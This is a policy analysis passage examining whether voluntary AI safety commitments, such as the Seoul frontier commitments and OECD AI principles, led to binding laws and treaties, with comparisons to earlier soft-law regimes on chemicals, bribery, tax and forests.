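Some companies later weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, which was to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all done so by July 2026. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements a few months earlier. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced its firm commitment with a promise to consider a pause in light of what its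 competitors were doing. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

The companies argue, plausibly, that if one careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer and the careful developer loses its influence over the technology. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on condition that several well-resourced companies, including American and Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. But the promise they had accepted in Seoul did not include that condition. The clause that lets approaches "evolve" was about how companies meet the commitments. It probably does not also let them make the central commitment conditional, but no one has the authority to decide the question.

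### The companies' objections

The Future of Life Institute's index ranked Mistral last of nine companies. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argued that the index penalises open models. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so its business customers can adapt a model and add the safety controls that suit them. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk.

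This is a reasonable objection to an overall grade that partly reflects how companies run their own products, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Meta signed the same promise as Mistral and was also releasing open models at the time of the Seoul summit, and it did publish a framework. The grades also call for caution because, according to Axios, the institute has long pressed for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. But the institute's finding that Mistral has published no framework doesn't depend on opinion, and METR had recorded the same thing.

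Chinese companies scored low, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautioned that self-governance and public disclosure are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese developers rely less on voluntary rules because the state already regulates them. This may explain why Zhipu did not publish a framework, though it makes the company's promise to publish one harder to understand.

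### Four laws with similar duties

Three laws already imposed duties that resemble parts of the Seoul commitments, and New York had enacted a fourth, when Axios suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Applies from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
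| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks over a model's lifetime, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

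The EU comes closest to making the whole Seoul package binding. Its AI Act sets developers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 spells out how they can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show by other means that it does (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

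Companies that follow the Code write a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. They define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code includes all the hardest Seoul promises. Companies still choose their own tiers, but they must now defend them to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

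The Code weakens the Seoul commitments mainly on publication. Companies give the full framework to the AI Office but do not have to publish all of it. Mistral has signed the Code, so the AI Office may see a framework that Mistral promised in Seoul to publish.

Of the seven Seoul signatories that the Future of Life Institute examined, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in full. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined to sign, and Z.ai took no public position. Joining the voluntary commitments therefore did not reliably indicate that a company would accept the rules that came next. Meta must still comply with the Act even though it did not sign the Code.

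The EU changed the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as the law firm White & Case notes. The European Commission had proposed it mainly to delay the separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law makes the company's own framework enforceable, but does not set the thresholds or order anyone to stop building a model. If a framework promises an outside test before each release and the company skips one, the state's attorney general can sue. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains unclear, and a fine of $1 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

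Under SB 53, a company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments contain much the same rule, but without a penalty. A drawback of this approach is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in the month after the law took effect. The timing alone does not show that the law was the reason, and the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute stressed competition instead.

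New York's law follows California's closely, but the bill was stronger when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. That ban would have turned the Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model into a legal duty, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December dropped it and cut the fines by 90%. The US Congress could also override both state laws. A presidential order of December 2025 opposed state rules on AI, but Zhang and colleagues note that such an order generally cannot displace them without an act of Congress.

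South Korea's law is the weakest of the four on this subject, even though the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. Its safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level few developers can afford. Companies report to the science ministry and do not have to publish a framework. The ministry can fine a company for ignoring an order to correct a breach, but not for the breach itself, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

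### Did the commitments lead to the laws?

xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, predicted that the Seoul commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation" in a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Laws with similar contents followed, but the commitments caused them only if lawmakers acted differently because of what happened in Seoul.

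The Seoul commitments could not have shaped the main terms of the EU AI Act, which negotiators had settled in December 2023. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their commitments. The Act's Code of Practice came later. Its drafters worked from late 2024 to July 2025, when companies were publishing their frameworks, and the Act required the drafters to take international approaches into account. They could have asked for many kinds of documents to meet the Act's general duties, but they chose a framework with risk tiers and conditions for going ahead, which strongly suggests that they borrowed from company practice.

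In February 2024, before the summit, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol and made them liable for some disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which left out the liability and relied on published frameworks, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The changes in between support a modest version of the first-step explanation. By 2025 most of the large American developers had published a framework, so a law mandating one required little more of them. This argument appears in the findings at the start of SB 53, which state that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill on similar grounds. Newsom had other reasons to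 prefer a lighter law, including the recommendations of an expert group he set up after the veto.

The findings refer to what companies were doing, not to the Seoul summit. Lawmakers could have copied the practice directly, since it began with Anthropic in 2023, before the summit. At most, the summit helped spread frameworks from three companies to twelve, which made them look like a normal part of the business by the time California and the EU were writing their rules. Without Seoul, both would probably still have regulated frontier models, perhaps with less agreement on what a framework should contain.

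The commitments could do little where a government was not ready to legislate, as in the United Kingdom. In May 2024 the trade magazine Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date. More than a year later, the UK, which had organised the list, still had no law on frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 report.

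Governments can also stop a model without using any of these rules. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version, with added safeguards, of a system that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, the most forceful government action against a frontier model. The order relied on export control law, which is much older than the Seoul commitments. The department later imposed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

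### Signatories outside the laws' reach

None of the four laws comes from China or the United Arab Emirates, which are home to five of the 20 signatories: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates. The EU Act covers foreign developers that put a sufficiently powerful model on the European market, and South Korea's law covers foreign companies that serve Korean users. A Chinese company that sells only at home has no obligations under either. California's SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups would not have to produce one even if they did business in the state.

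Chinese developers do face binding rules at home. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their model and pass a security assessment before releasing a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Regulators check, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. Zhang and colleagues describe these rules as aimed mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend that China require frameworks like those in the EU and the United States.

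China also has its own voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised through a state-backed industry alliance to assess and test their models for safety. Five more joined an updated version in July 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek have never signed the Seoul commitments, but they don't reject all safety pledges, and may prefer one backed by their own government.

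The new laws apply mostly to companies that were already keeping at least part of their promise. Of the eight signatories without a full framework in December 2025, four were Chinese or Emirati. IBM, Inflection and Samsung may also fall outside the rules if they have not trained a large enough model. Mistral, the eighth, is the most likely to be covered, since it is based in the EU and has signed the Code.

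## Whether adherents went on to accept binding rules on AI

The AI Convention is the most direct test of whether governments that join voluntary principles go on to accept binding rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. If adherence leads to binding commitments, Adherents should sign and ratify the treaty more often than similar countries that never adhered.

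By early December 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it. Bosnia is neither an OECD member nor an Adherent. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, so its rules do not yet bind anyone.

### What the Convention requires

The final text from the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to have measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if a city used AI to select benefit claims for fraud checks, a party would have to ensure that officials document the system and that claimants can complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision based largely on it. The OECD's principles also advise organisations to give people the information they need to challenge an AI system's output, but do not mention a right to complain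 to an authority.

Parties must also assess, reduce and monitor the risks of AI systems, and require tests before first use "where appropriate". They must consider whether to ban uses they regard as incompatible with human rights. Each party must have an independent domestic body with enough powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. These last two duties go well beyond what a country accepts by adhering to the OECD principles.

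The Convention leaves governments a lot of discretion. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a party may rely on existing laws, and its measures may include guidance and other steps without legal force. The Convention has no court to rule on disputes, which the parties settle by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a party can leave with three to four months' notice. On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, it therefore scores high on obligation but fairly low on precision and delegation. A country with sound laws on data protection and discrimination might be able to ratify it without changing much.

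Parties to the treaty have the most discretion over how they treat private companies. They must apply the treaty in full to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's fraud checks. For other companies, parties must "address risks and impacts" and declare how they will do so. They can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. A government could ratify the treaty and meet part of a binding duty with a voluntary code for banks that use AI to assess loans.

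The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had long held that a treaty on AI should cover private companies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's approach to companies to its origin in the Council of Europe. Three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies, according to the Dutch government's database entry on the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine, the only signatory that is certainly a non-member Adherent, chose "other appropriate measures".

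The Convention also has three exceptions. It does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law, and ordinary police work remains covered. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

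### When the treaty will enter into force

At least three of the five ratifications must come from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member. Bosnia and Herzegovina, a member, ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe had recorded no further signature or ratification of the treaty by late November.

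The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from members. Norway, Switzerland and Japan would be enough. Canada, Japan and the United States would bring the total to five, but the treaty would still not take effect because Bosnia would be the only member among them. The treaty takes effect at the start of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came on 15 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

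### Which adherents could sign, and which did

Before the treaty enters into force, only the EU and the countries that helped write it may sign. Those countries are the 46 members of the Council of Europe and 11 others: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Any other country can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

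| Adherent outside the OECD | When it adhered | Could it sign? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | By December 2023 | Yes | Signed in May 2025, not ratified |
| Uruguay (adherence unconfirmed) | Possibly by June 2025 | Yes | Signed in September 2025, not ratified |
| Malta | By December 2023 | Yes | Covered through the EU |
| Romania | May 2019 | Yes | Covered through the EU |
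| Argentina | May 2019 | Yes | Negotiated but did not sign |
| Peru | May 2019 | Yes | Negotiated but did not sign |
| Brazil | May 2019 | No | Needs an invitation |
| Egypt | By December 2023 | No | Needs an invitation |
| Singapore | By December 2023 | No | Needs an invitation |
| Saudi Arabia | June 2025 | No | Needs an invitation |

Uruguay's status as an adherent is uncertain. The OECD (2024) did not list it among the eight non-member adherents as of December 2023, but it may be the unnamed tenth state in the Saudi Gazette's June 2025 count.

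The four countries at the bottom of the table have not refused anything. The Council of Europe had opened the negotiations to interested countries that shared its values, and these four did not take part, so their absence is at most weak evidence about their attitude. Brazil does not avoid the organisation's treaties in general, as it signed one against match-fixing in sport in October 2026.

Malta and Romania are also poor evidence, because the EU acts for all 27 members on the Convention and none has signed it separately. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) bases the EU's ratification on the AI Act, which already harmonises the rules across the Union. Malta and Romania will therefore have the same obligations under the treaty as EU members that are not known to have adhered to the principles, such as Cyprus.

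That leaves three or four countries for the test, depending on whether Uruguay is an Adherent. Ukraine and Uruguay signed, and Argentina and Peru did not. If one of three countries signed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of signing runs from about 1% to 91%. If two of four signed, it runs from about 7% to 93%. Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because the countries are not a random sample.

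Ukraine had adhered to the principles at least 17 months before it signed the treaty, but this timing is weak evidence that adherence was a first step towards signing. As a member of the Council of Europe, Ukraine was entitled to take part in drafting the treaty from 2022, so it may have been involved in the binding text before it joined the voluntary one.

Uruguay is even weaker evidence that adherence leads to binding commitments. In May 2024, the OECD counted eight non-member adherents, not including Uruguay. The Council of Europe adopted the finished treaty that same month. If Uruguay adhered after that, it had already helped to negotiate binding rules, so adherence could at most have made it more likely to sign.

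The earliest adherents to the principles have done the least to commit to the Convention. AIhub reported that six non-members adhered in May 2019. Three of them, Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru, later took part in negotiating the Convention, but none of the three has signed it, seven years after adhering to the principles.

### Countries that signed without adhering

Ten signatories appear neither on the OECD's membership list nor among the eight non-member adherents as of December 2023: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and San Marino. One of them could be the unnamed tenth state in the Saudi Gazette's count, but the other nine would still have signed without adhering. Adherence is therefore not necessary for signing the treaty, and Argentina and Peru show that it is not sufficient either.

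A fairer comparison includes all the countries that could have signed. The table below leaves out the EU's 27 members, because the EU acts for them, and Uruguay, because its status is unclear. It counts OECD members as Adherents.

| Countries that could sign | Adherents that signed | Other countries that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | 5 of 6 (83%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Other countries that negotiated | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 1 |
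| All | 9 of 15 (60%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

Overall, Adherents were slightly less likely to sign than countries that had never adhered, because most Adherents are outside the Council of Europe, where governments of all kinds signed less often. Among Council of Europe members, Adherents were slightly more likely to sign, but if Ukraine had not signed, their rate would have been 67%, below the rate for members that had never adhered.

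Membership of the Council of Europe explains the pattern much better. Of its 19 members outside the EU, 15 have signed the treaty (79%). The exceptions are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Of the 11 countries outside the Council that helped to negotiate the treaty, including Uruguay, five have signed (45%).

Signing seems to be routine for many members. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the Convention on the same day as two other Council of Europe treaties, on trafficking in human organs and on protecting lawyers. When Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, its justice minister signed three of the organisation's treaties at one meeting, and the Albanian government (2026) gave special importance to the one on compensation claims for Ukraine. North Macedonia signed in its capital, Skopje, with the organisation's secretary general, Alain Berset, present, according to MIA's *North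 Macedonia signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Candidates for EU membership have another motive to sign, since they must bring their laws into line with the EU's, and the EU has ratified the treaty. This may have influenced some governments, but candidates have signed at about the same rate as the other non-EU members of the Council of Europe. Seven of the nine countries that the EU recognised as candidates when the treaty opened have signed (78%): Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Eight of the ten other non-EU members have signed (80%), including Andorra and Switzerland.

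Ukraine is both a member of the Council of Europe and a candidate for the EU. Most countries in that position signed without having adhered to any OECD instrument, so Ukraine would probably have signed even if it had not adhered to one.

The voluntary texts did influence the treaty. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe lists the OECD Recommendation and the G7's Hiroshima principles and code among the documents that the negotiators took into account. The treaty also borrows the OECD's definition. Countries that had never adhered to the Recommendation then signed a treaty that draws on it, so the OECD influenced them through the treaty's wording without their having to join first.

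### Signatures that no ratification has followed

Signing a treaty may itself be weak evidence that a government is willing to be bound by it. The government gets the ceremony and publicity on the day it signs, but the reports, the oversight body and the legal exposure come only after it ratifies and the treaty enters into force. Until then, it has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which even an unwilling government can accept.

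The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, two months before a presidential election. The next administration refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 and later opposed state laws on AI, but the country is still listed as a signatory. The officials who arranged the signature were probably sincere, but other governments could learn little from it about what the country would do six months later.

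Canada signed a treaty on AI on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit. Its proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have set binding rules at home, but it had died a month earlier when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Unlike the bill, the signature did not need a vote in Parliament.

Japan signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and three months later its parliament passed an AI law that promotes research and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but sets no fines. Japan had not ratified the convention by December 2026, though it could perhaps do so on the basis of this law, because the convention allows voluntary measures for private companies.

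These governments may have intended to ratify despite the delay, since treaties often take years to pass through national procedures. Even the EU needed 20 months. The Commission made its proposal in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But 27 months after the treaty opened, only one of the ten first-day signatories had ratified it, and that one already had a stricter law.

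The EU's case also shows that ratifying a treaty can require little change. European Interest describes the AI Act and related laws as setting a higher standard of protection than the Convention, so by ratifying it the EU promised other countries little that it was not already doing. The selection effect seen in voluntary adherence also appears here in ratification.

Bosnia and Herzegovina is harder to interpret. In 2025 its Council of Ministers instructed the human rights ministry to sign and then prepare the papers for ratification (*Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session*, 2025). It signed in December and ratified less than eleven months later. Because the decision to sign included a plan to ratify, this signature is more informative than most. Whether ratification changes much will depend on the oversight body that Bosnia sets up and on the first report it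 submits.

### AI laws in adherent countries

A government can also accept binding rules by passing a domestic law. Peru, which adhered in 2019, is the best example among the non-member adherents. In July 2023, its Congress passed Law 31814, a short statute promoting the use of AI.

The Peruvian law takes much of its wording from the OECD. It defines AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve people's well-being, raise productivity and help with global challenges, wording that is close to a translation of a sentence in the OECD's background notes to the Recommendation. Its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2019 version, which the OECD replaced four months after the law passed. The rest of the law mostly states principles and lists tasks for the government.

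The Peruvian government set more demanding rules in September 2025, when it issued regulations under the law. These ban some uses of AI, such as deceptive manipulation of people's decisions, and classify others as high-risk, including systems that select workers or assess creditworthiness. Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties on transparency and human oversight, which take effect in stages. The categories resemble those in the EU's AI Act and have no counterpart in the OECD principles. The regulations set no fines, so enforcement depends largely on other laws, such as the data protection law.

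Peru fits the first-step explanation most closely. It joined a voluntary text, used some of the wording in a statute and then added duties. But it also began OECD accession talks in 2022, which gave it a reason to show progress on AI whether or not adherence had changed its officials' views. Peru had also not signed the AI Convention, so its willingness to regulate AI at home had not extended to a treaty.

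In 2021 the lower house of Brazil's Congress passed a short bill in the OECD's style, which consisted mainly of principles and left most regulation to existing agencies. Critics considered it too weak, and the Senate asked a commission of legal experts for a new draft. This led to Bill 2338, which moved away from the OECD's style and passed the Senate in December 2024.

Bill 2338 bans some uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk systems and gives people the right to have decisions explained and to contest them. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) for each breach. Its definition of an AI system is similar to the OECD's, but its structure follows the EU's AI Act and Brazil's own data protection law. The lower house was still considering the bill a year later.

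The Brazilian case can support either explanation. The OECD-style bill started a debate that led to a stronger proposal, as the first-step explanation predicts. But legislators who wanted binding duties had to look elsewhere for them, and if the Senate had accepted the first bill, it could have become an excuse for doing no more.

Singapore has stayed with voluntary rules for AI in general. Its regulators published a model framework for companies in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its principles, and have since added versions for generative AI and AI agents. They also developed AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their systems against 11 principles that its makers describe as consistent with those of the OECD and the EU.

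Singapore has legislated where it has seen a specific danger, but it has not passed a general AI law. In October 2024 its parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections, and its data protection law applies to AI as it does to other software. Singapore has the officials and expertise to write a general AI law, so lack of experience cannot explain why it has not. This fits the view that states often choose soft law on its merits.

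Saudi Arabia had no general AI law when it adhered in June 2025. Its binding data protection law predated adherence. Its AI ethics principles of 2023 are guidance, and they sort systems into risk levels like those of the EU's AI Act. At the time of adherence, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *السعودية تعزز مكانتها في الذكاء الاصطناعي وتنضم إلى OECD* (2025) reported that the data and AI authority was continuing to develop regulatory frameworks and issue accreditation certificates. A company may want such a certificate for its reputation, but it is not the same as a legal duty. Eighteen months is also too short to judge what adherence will lead to.

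Ukraine is the only one of these governments that planned voluntary rules as a first stage. In October 2023 its digital ministry published a roadmap to give companies guidance, voluntary codes and risk assessment tools first, and then introduce a law similar to the EU's AI Act. Several Ukrainian technology companies signed a voluntary code in 2024. The plan closely fits the first-step explanation, but Ukraine will have to adopt EU law anyway if it wants to join the Union.

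Countries that never adhered have also passed general AI laws. Kazakhstan did so in November 2025 and Viet Nam in December, and China has regulated generative AI since 2023. Viet Nam belongs to the Friends Group, but Kazakhstan was not on the group's October 2025 list.

By the end of 2025, Peru appears to have been the only one of the seven confirmed non-member Adherents outside the EU with a general AI law in force, a rate of 14%. The rate was lower among the roughly 140 countries outside the OECD, the EU and the list of Adherents, of which only a handful had such a law. But without Peru's law, the Adherents' rate would have been zero. The Adherents also include some of the larger and better-staffed governments outside the OECD, which would be more likely to regulate AI early whether or not they had joined.

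## What happened to voluntary commitments in other fields

The AI record is too short to show whether voluntary commitments lead to binding ones, with nine non-member Adherents and a treaty that opened for signature in 2024. Other fields have longer records. Governments followed voluntary texts on hazardous chemicals, foreign bribery and tax transparency with binding agreements within about a decade. But they have never agreed on a global forest treaty, and the OECD's rules for multinational companies are still voluntary for the companies after 50 years.

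### Hazardous chemicals

In the 1980s a company could export a pesticide that its own government had banned, and officials in the importing country might not know about the ban. Peter Hough, who has written on the history of these rules, says the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, inspired a voluntary code on pesticides from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The UN Environment Programme wrote similar guidelines for chemicals in general. In 1989, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Rotterdam Convention*, policymakers added to both texts a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent.

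Under this procedure, an importing government receives information about a listed chemical and states whether it will accept future shipments. Exporting countries are supposed to respect the answer. Suppose Ghana refuses a pesticide and a German company ships it there anyway. Germany would have broken no legal obligation under the voluntary version by allowing the shipment, but a party to the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 is in breach if it does nothing to stop its exporters. Each party must also notify the treaty's secretariat when it bans or severely restricts a chemical at home, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment organisation.

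The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio set a deadline of 2000 for this work. Negotiators began talks in March 1996 and finished two years early. Governments then followed the new procedure voluntarily until the treaty took effect. During that time, more than 170 countries named national authorities to handle the paperwork, according to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *History of the negotiations of the Rotterdam Convention*.

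Far fewer countries quickly accepted the legal duty. Yearly figures from the International Trade Centre show that 53 had ratified by the end of 2003, less than a third of the number taking part voluntarily. According to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, the treaty took effect in February 2004 and the voluntary procedure ended two years later. Another 49 countries ratified in 2004 and 2005, compared with 19 in the following two years. Some of the 49 may have ratified sooner because the end of the voluntary procedure would leave non-parties outside the system. By 2013 the total was 154.

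Of the five cases, this one best supports the first-step explanation. Governments had already set up offices, agreed on a list of chemicals and practised the procedure, so the treaty legally required work their officials were already doing. Shelton cites Rotterdam as an example of how drafting a non-binding text can help states reach the consensus they need for a treaty. But the voluntary scheme cannot have persuaded governments through proven results. A commentary in *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997) found that a lack of data made it very hard to judge whether the scheme had worked, and called this a major failing.

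The European Community also had a reason to want a treaty, because it had made the procedure compulsory for its own exporters in 1992 and its companies would benefit if their competitors had to follow it too. The United States signed the Convention in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### Foreign bribery

The OECD moved from a voluntary text on bribery to a treaty in less than four years. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Most other wealthy countries did not, and some, including France and Germany, let companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they were losing contracts, and in 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement through the OECD.

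The OECD's 1994 Recommendation asked members to take effective measures against foreign bribery but let them choose the measures. The main problem remained that a country acting alone would put its own exporters at a disadvantage. The 1997 Convention required every party to make foreign bribery a crime. It was designed to take effect only once it had been ratified by five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten countries' combined exports. A government could therefore ratify without much fear that its main competitors would stay out.

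Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and Slovakia signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention alongside the OECD countries in December 1997, though none of the five was a member. The OECD had addressed its 1994 Recommendation on bribery only to members, so these five are weak evidence that voluntary adherence prepares a non-member for a treaty. They show that non-members will accept binding rules at the outset if doing so gives them a place in a group they want to join. Slovakia joined the OECD in 2000 and Chile in 2010.

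Parties also accepted outside review. Examiners from two other countries assess each party's laws and prosecutions, and the country under review can comment on the report but cannot veto it. In 2006 the United Kingdom dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery criticised the decision and pressed the government to replace its outdated bribery law, which Parliament did in 2010. Domestic campaigners also wanted the new law, and they could quote the reviewers' official finding.

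The Recommendation helped to organise the negotiations, and the working group created to follow up on it later monitored the treaty. But American pressure to place foreign competitors under the same legal burden as American companies was decisive.

### Tax transparency

Tax havens made political commitments years before they did much to carry them out. In 2000 the OECD named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens, nearly all of them small non-members, and asked them to promise to share information with foreign tax authorities. About 30 jurisdictions had made the promise by 2002. Most then signed few of the bilateral agreements needed to put it into practice.

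Tax havens moved much faster once they faced a penalty. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders threatened sanctions against uncooperative jurisdictions, and the OECD published a list that sorted countries by their progress. To reach the top category, a jurisdiction needed at least 12 agreements to exchange tax information. Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay left the bottom category within days by making the required commitment. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) counts more than 300 treaties that tax havens signed between the G20 summit and the end of 2009.

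The target of 12 treaties was easy to check but easy to game. Some havens reached it partly by signing with each other, or with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, whose residents had little money to hide. Johannesen and Zucman found that tax evaders mostly moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country, rather than bringing it home.

Governments closed some of these gaps later. From 2010, an international body called the Global Forum reviewed each member's laws and practice, treating OECD and non-OECD members equally. More than 100 jurisdictions now automatically send each other data on bank accounts every year. The early promises may have helped, because a haven that had already accepted the standard would have struggled to object to it in 2009. But the promises were up to nine years old by then, and the burst of signing began when the G20 threatened sanctions.

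### Forests and multinational companies

Governments at the 1992 Rio summit adopted the Forest Principles, a compromise text whose title begins with the words "non-legally binding", because they could not agree on a treaty. The United States, Canada and European countries wanted a treaty, but Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw it as an attempt to control how they used their own land, with little money offered in return.

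The years of meetings that followed changed some governments' positions but did not produce agreement on a treaty. By 1997 Malaysia had moved to supporting a treaty, while the United States had moved to opposing one. In 2000 the UN set up a permanent forum on forests, and in 2007 governments agreed on another non-binding text, with four global objectives such as reversing the loss of forest cover. The forum gave officials the regular contact that is supposed to build trust and shared ideas, but more than 30 years after Rio there is still no global treaty on protecting forests.

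The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, from 1976, are a mixed case. They recommend standards on subjects such as labour rights, the environment and, since 2011, human rights, but impose no legal duty on companies. In the 1970s developing countries wanted a binding UN code for multinationals, but most wealthy countries preferred a voluntary one, and the UN abandoned its code in the early 1990s.

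A Decision of the OECD Council legally requires governments that adhere to the Guidelines to set up National Contact Points, a duty that Uruguay and other non-members accepted when they joined the Guidelines. If a trade union complains that a mining company has ignored the Guidelines, the contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot fine the company or order it to do anything.

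The OECD could have used the same arrangement for AI by adopting a Decision that required each Adherent to run an office to hear complaints about AI systems. This would have bound governments without binding companies. It would also have made joining a better sign of commitment, because even a government that wanted only publicity would have had to pay for the office and put up with its findings.

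Part of what the Guidelines recommend became binding after about 40 years. France in 2017 and the EU in 2024 passed laws that require large companies to look for and deal with human rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains. As with AI safety frameworks, this happened through domestic or EU law, without a global treaty.

### Why famous successes are a poor guide

People who argue that soft law becomes binding usually cite the cases where it did. Shelton observes that states adopted a non-binding declaration before nearly all recent global human rights treaties. This doesn't establish how often declarations lead to treaties, because it leaves out the declarations that no treaty followed. If governments issued 100 declarations and 12 led to treaties, someone who looked only at the treaties would find a declaration before each one but miss the other 88 declarations.

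A fairer test starts from all the voluntary commitments in a field, including forgotten ones. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) comes close to this for the environment. It searches nearly 700 international agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

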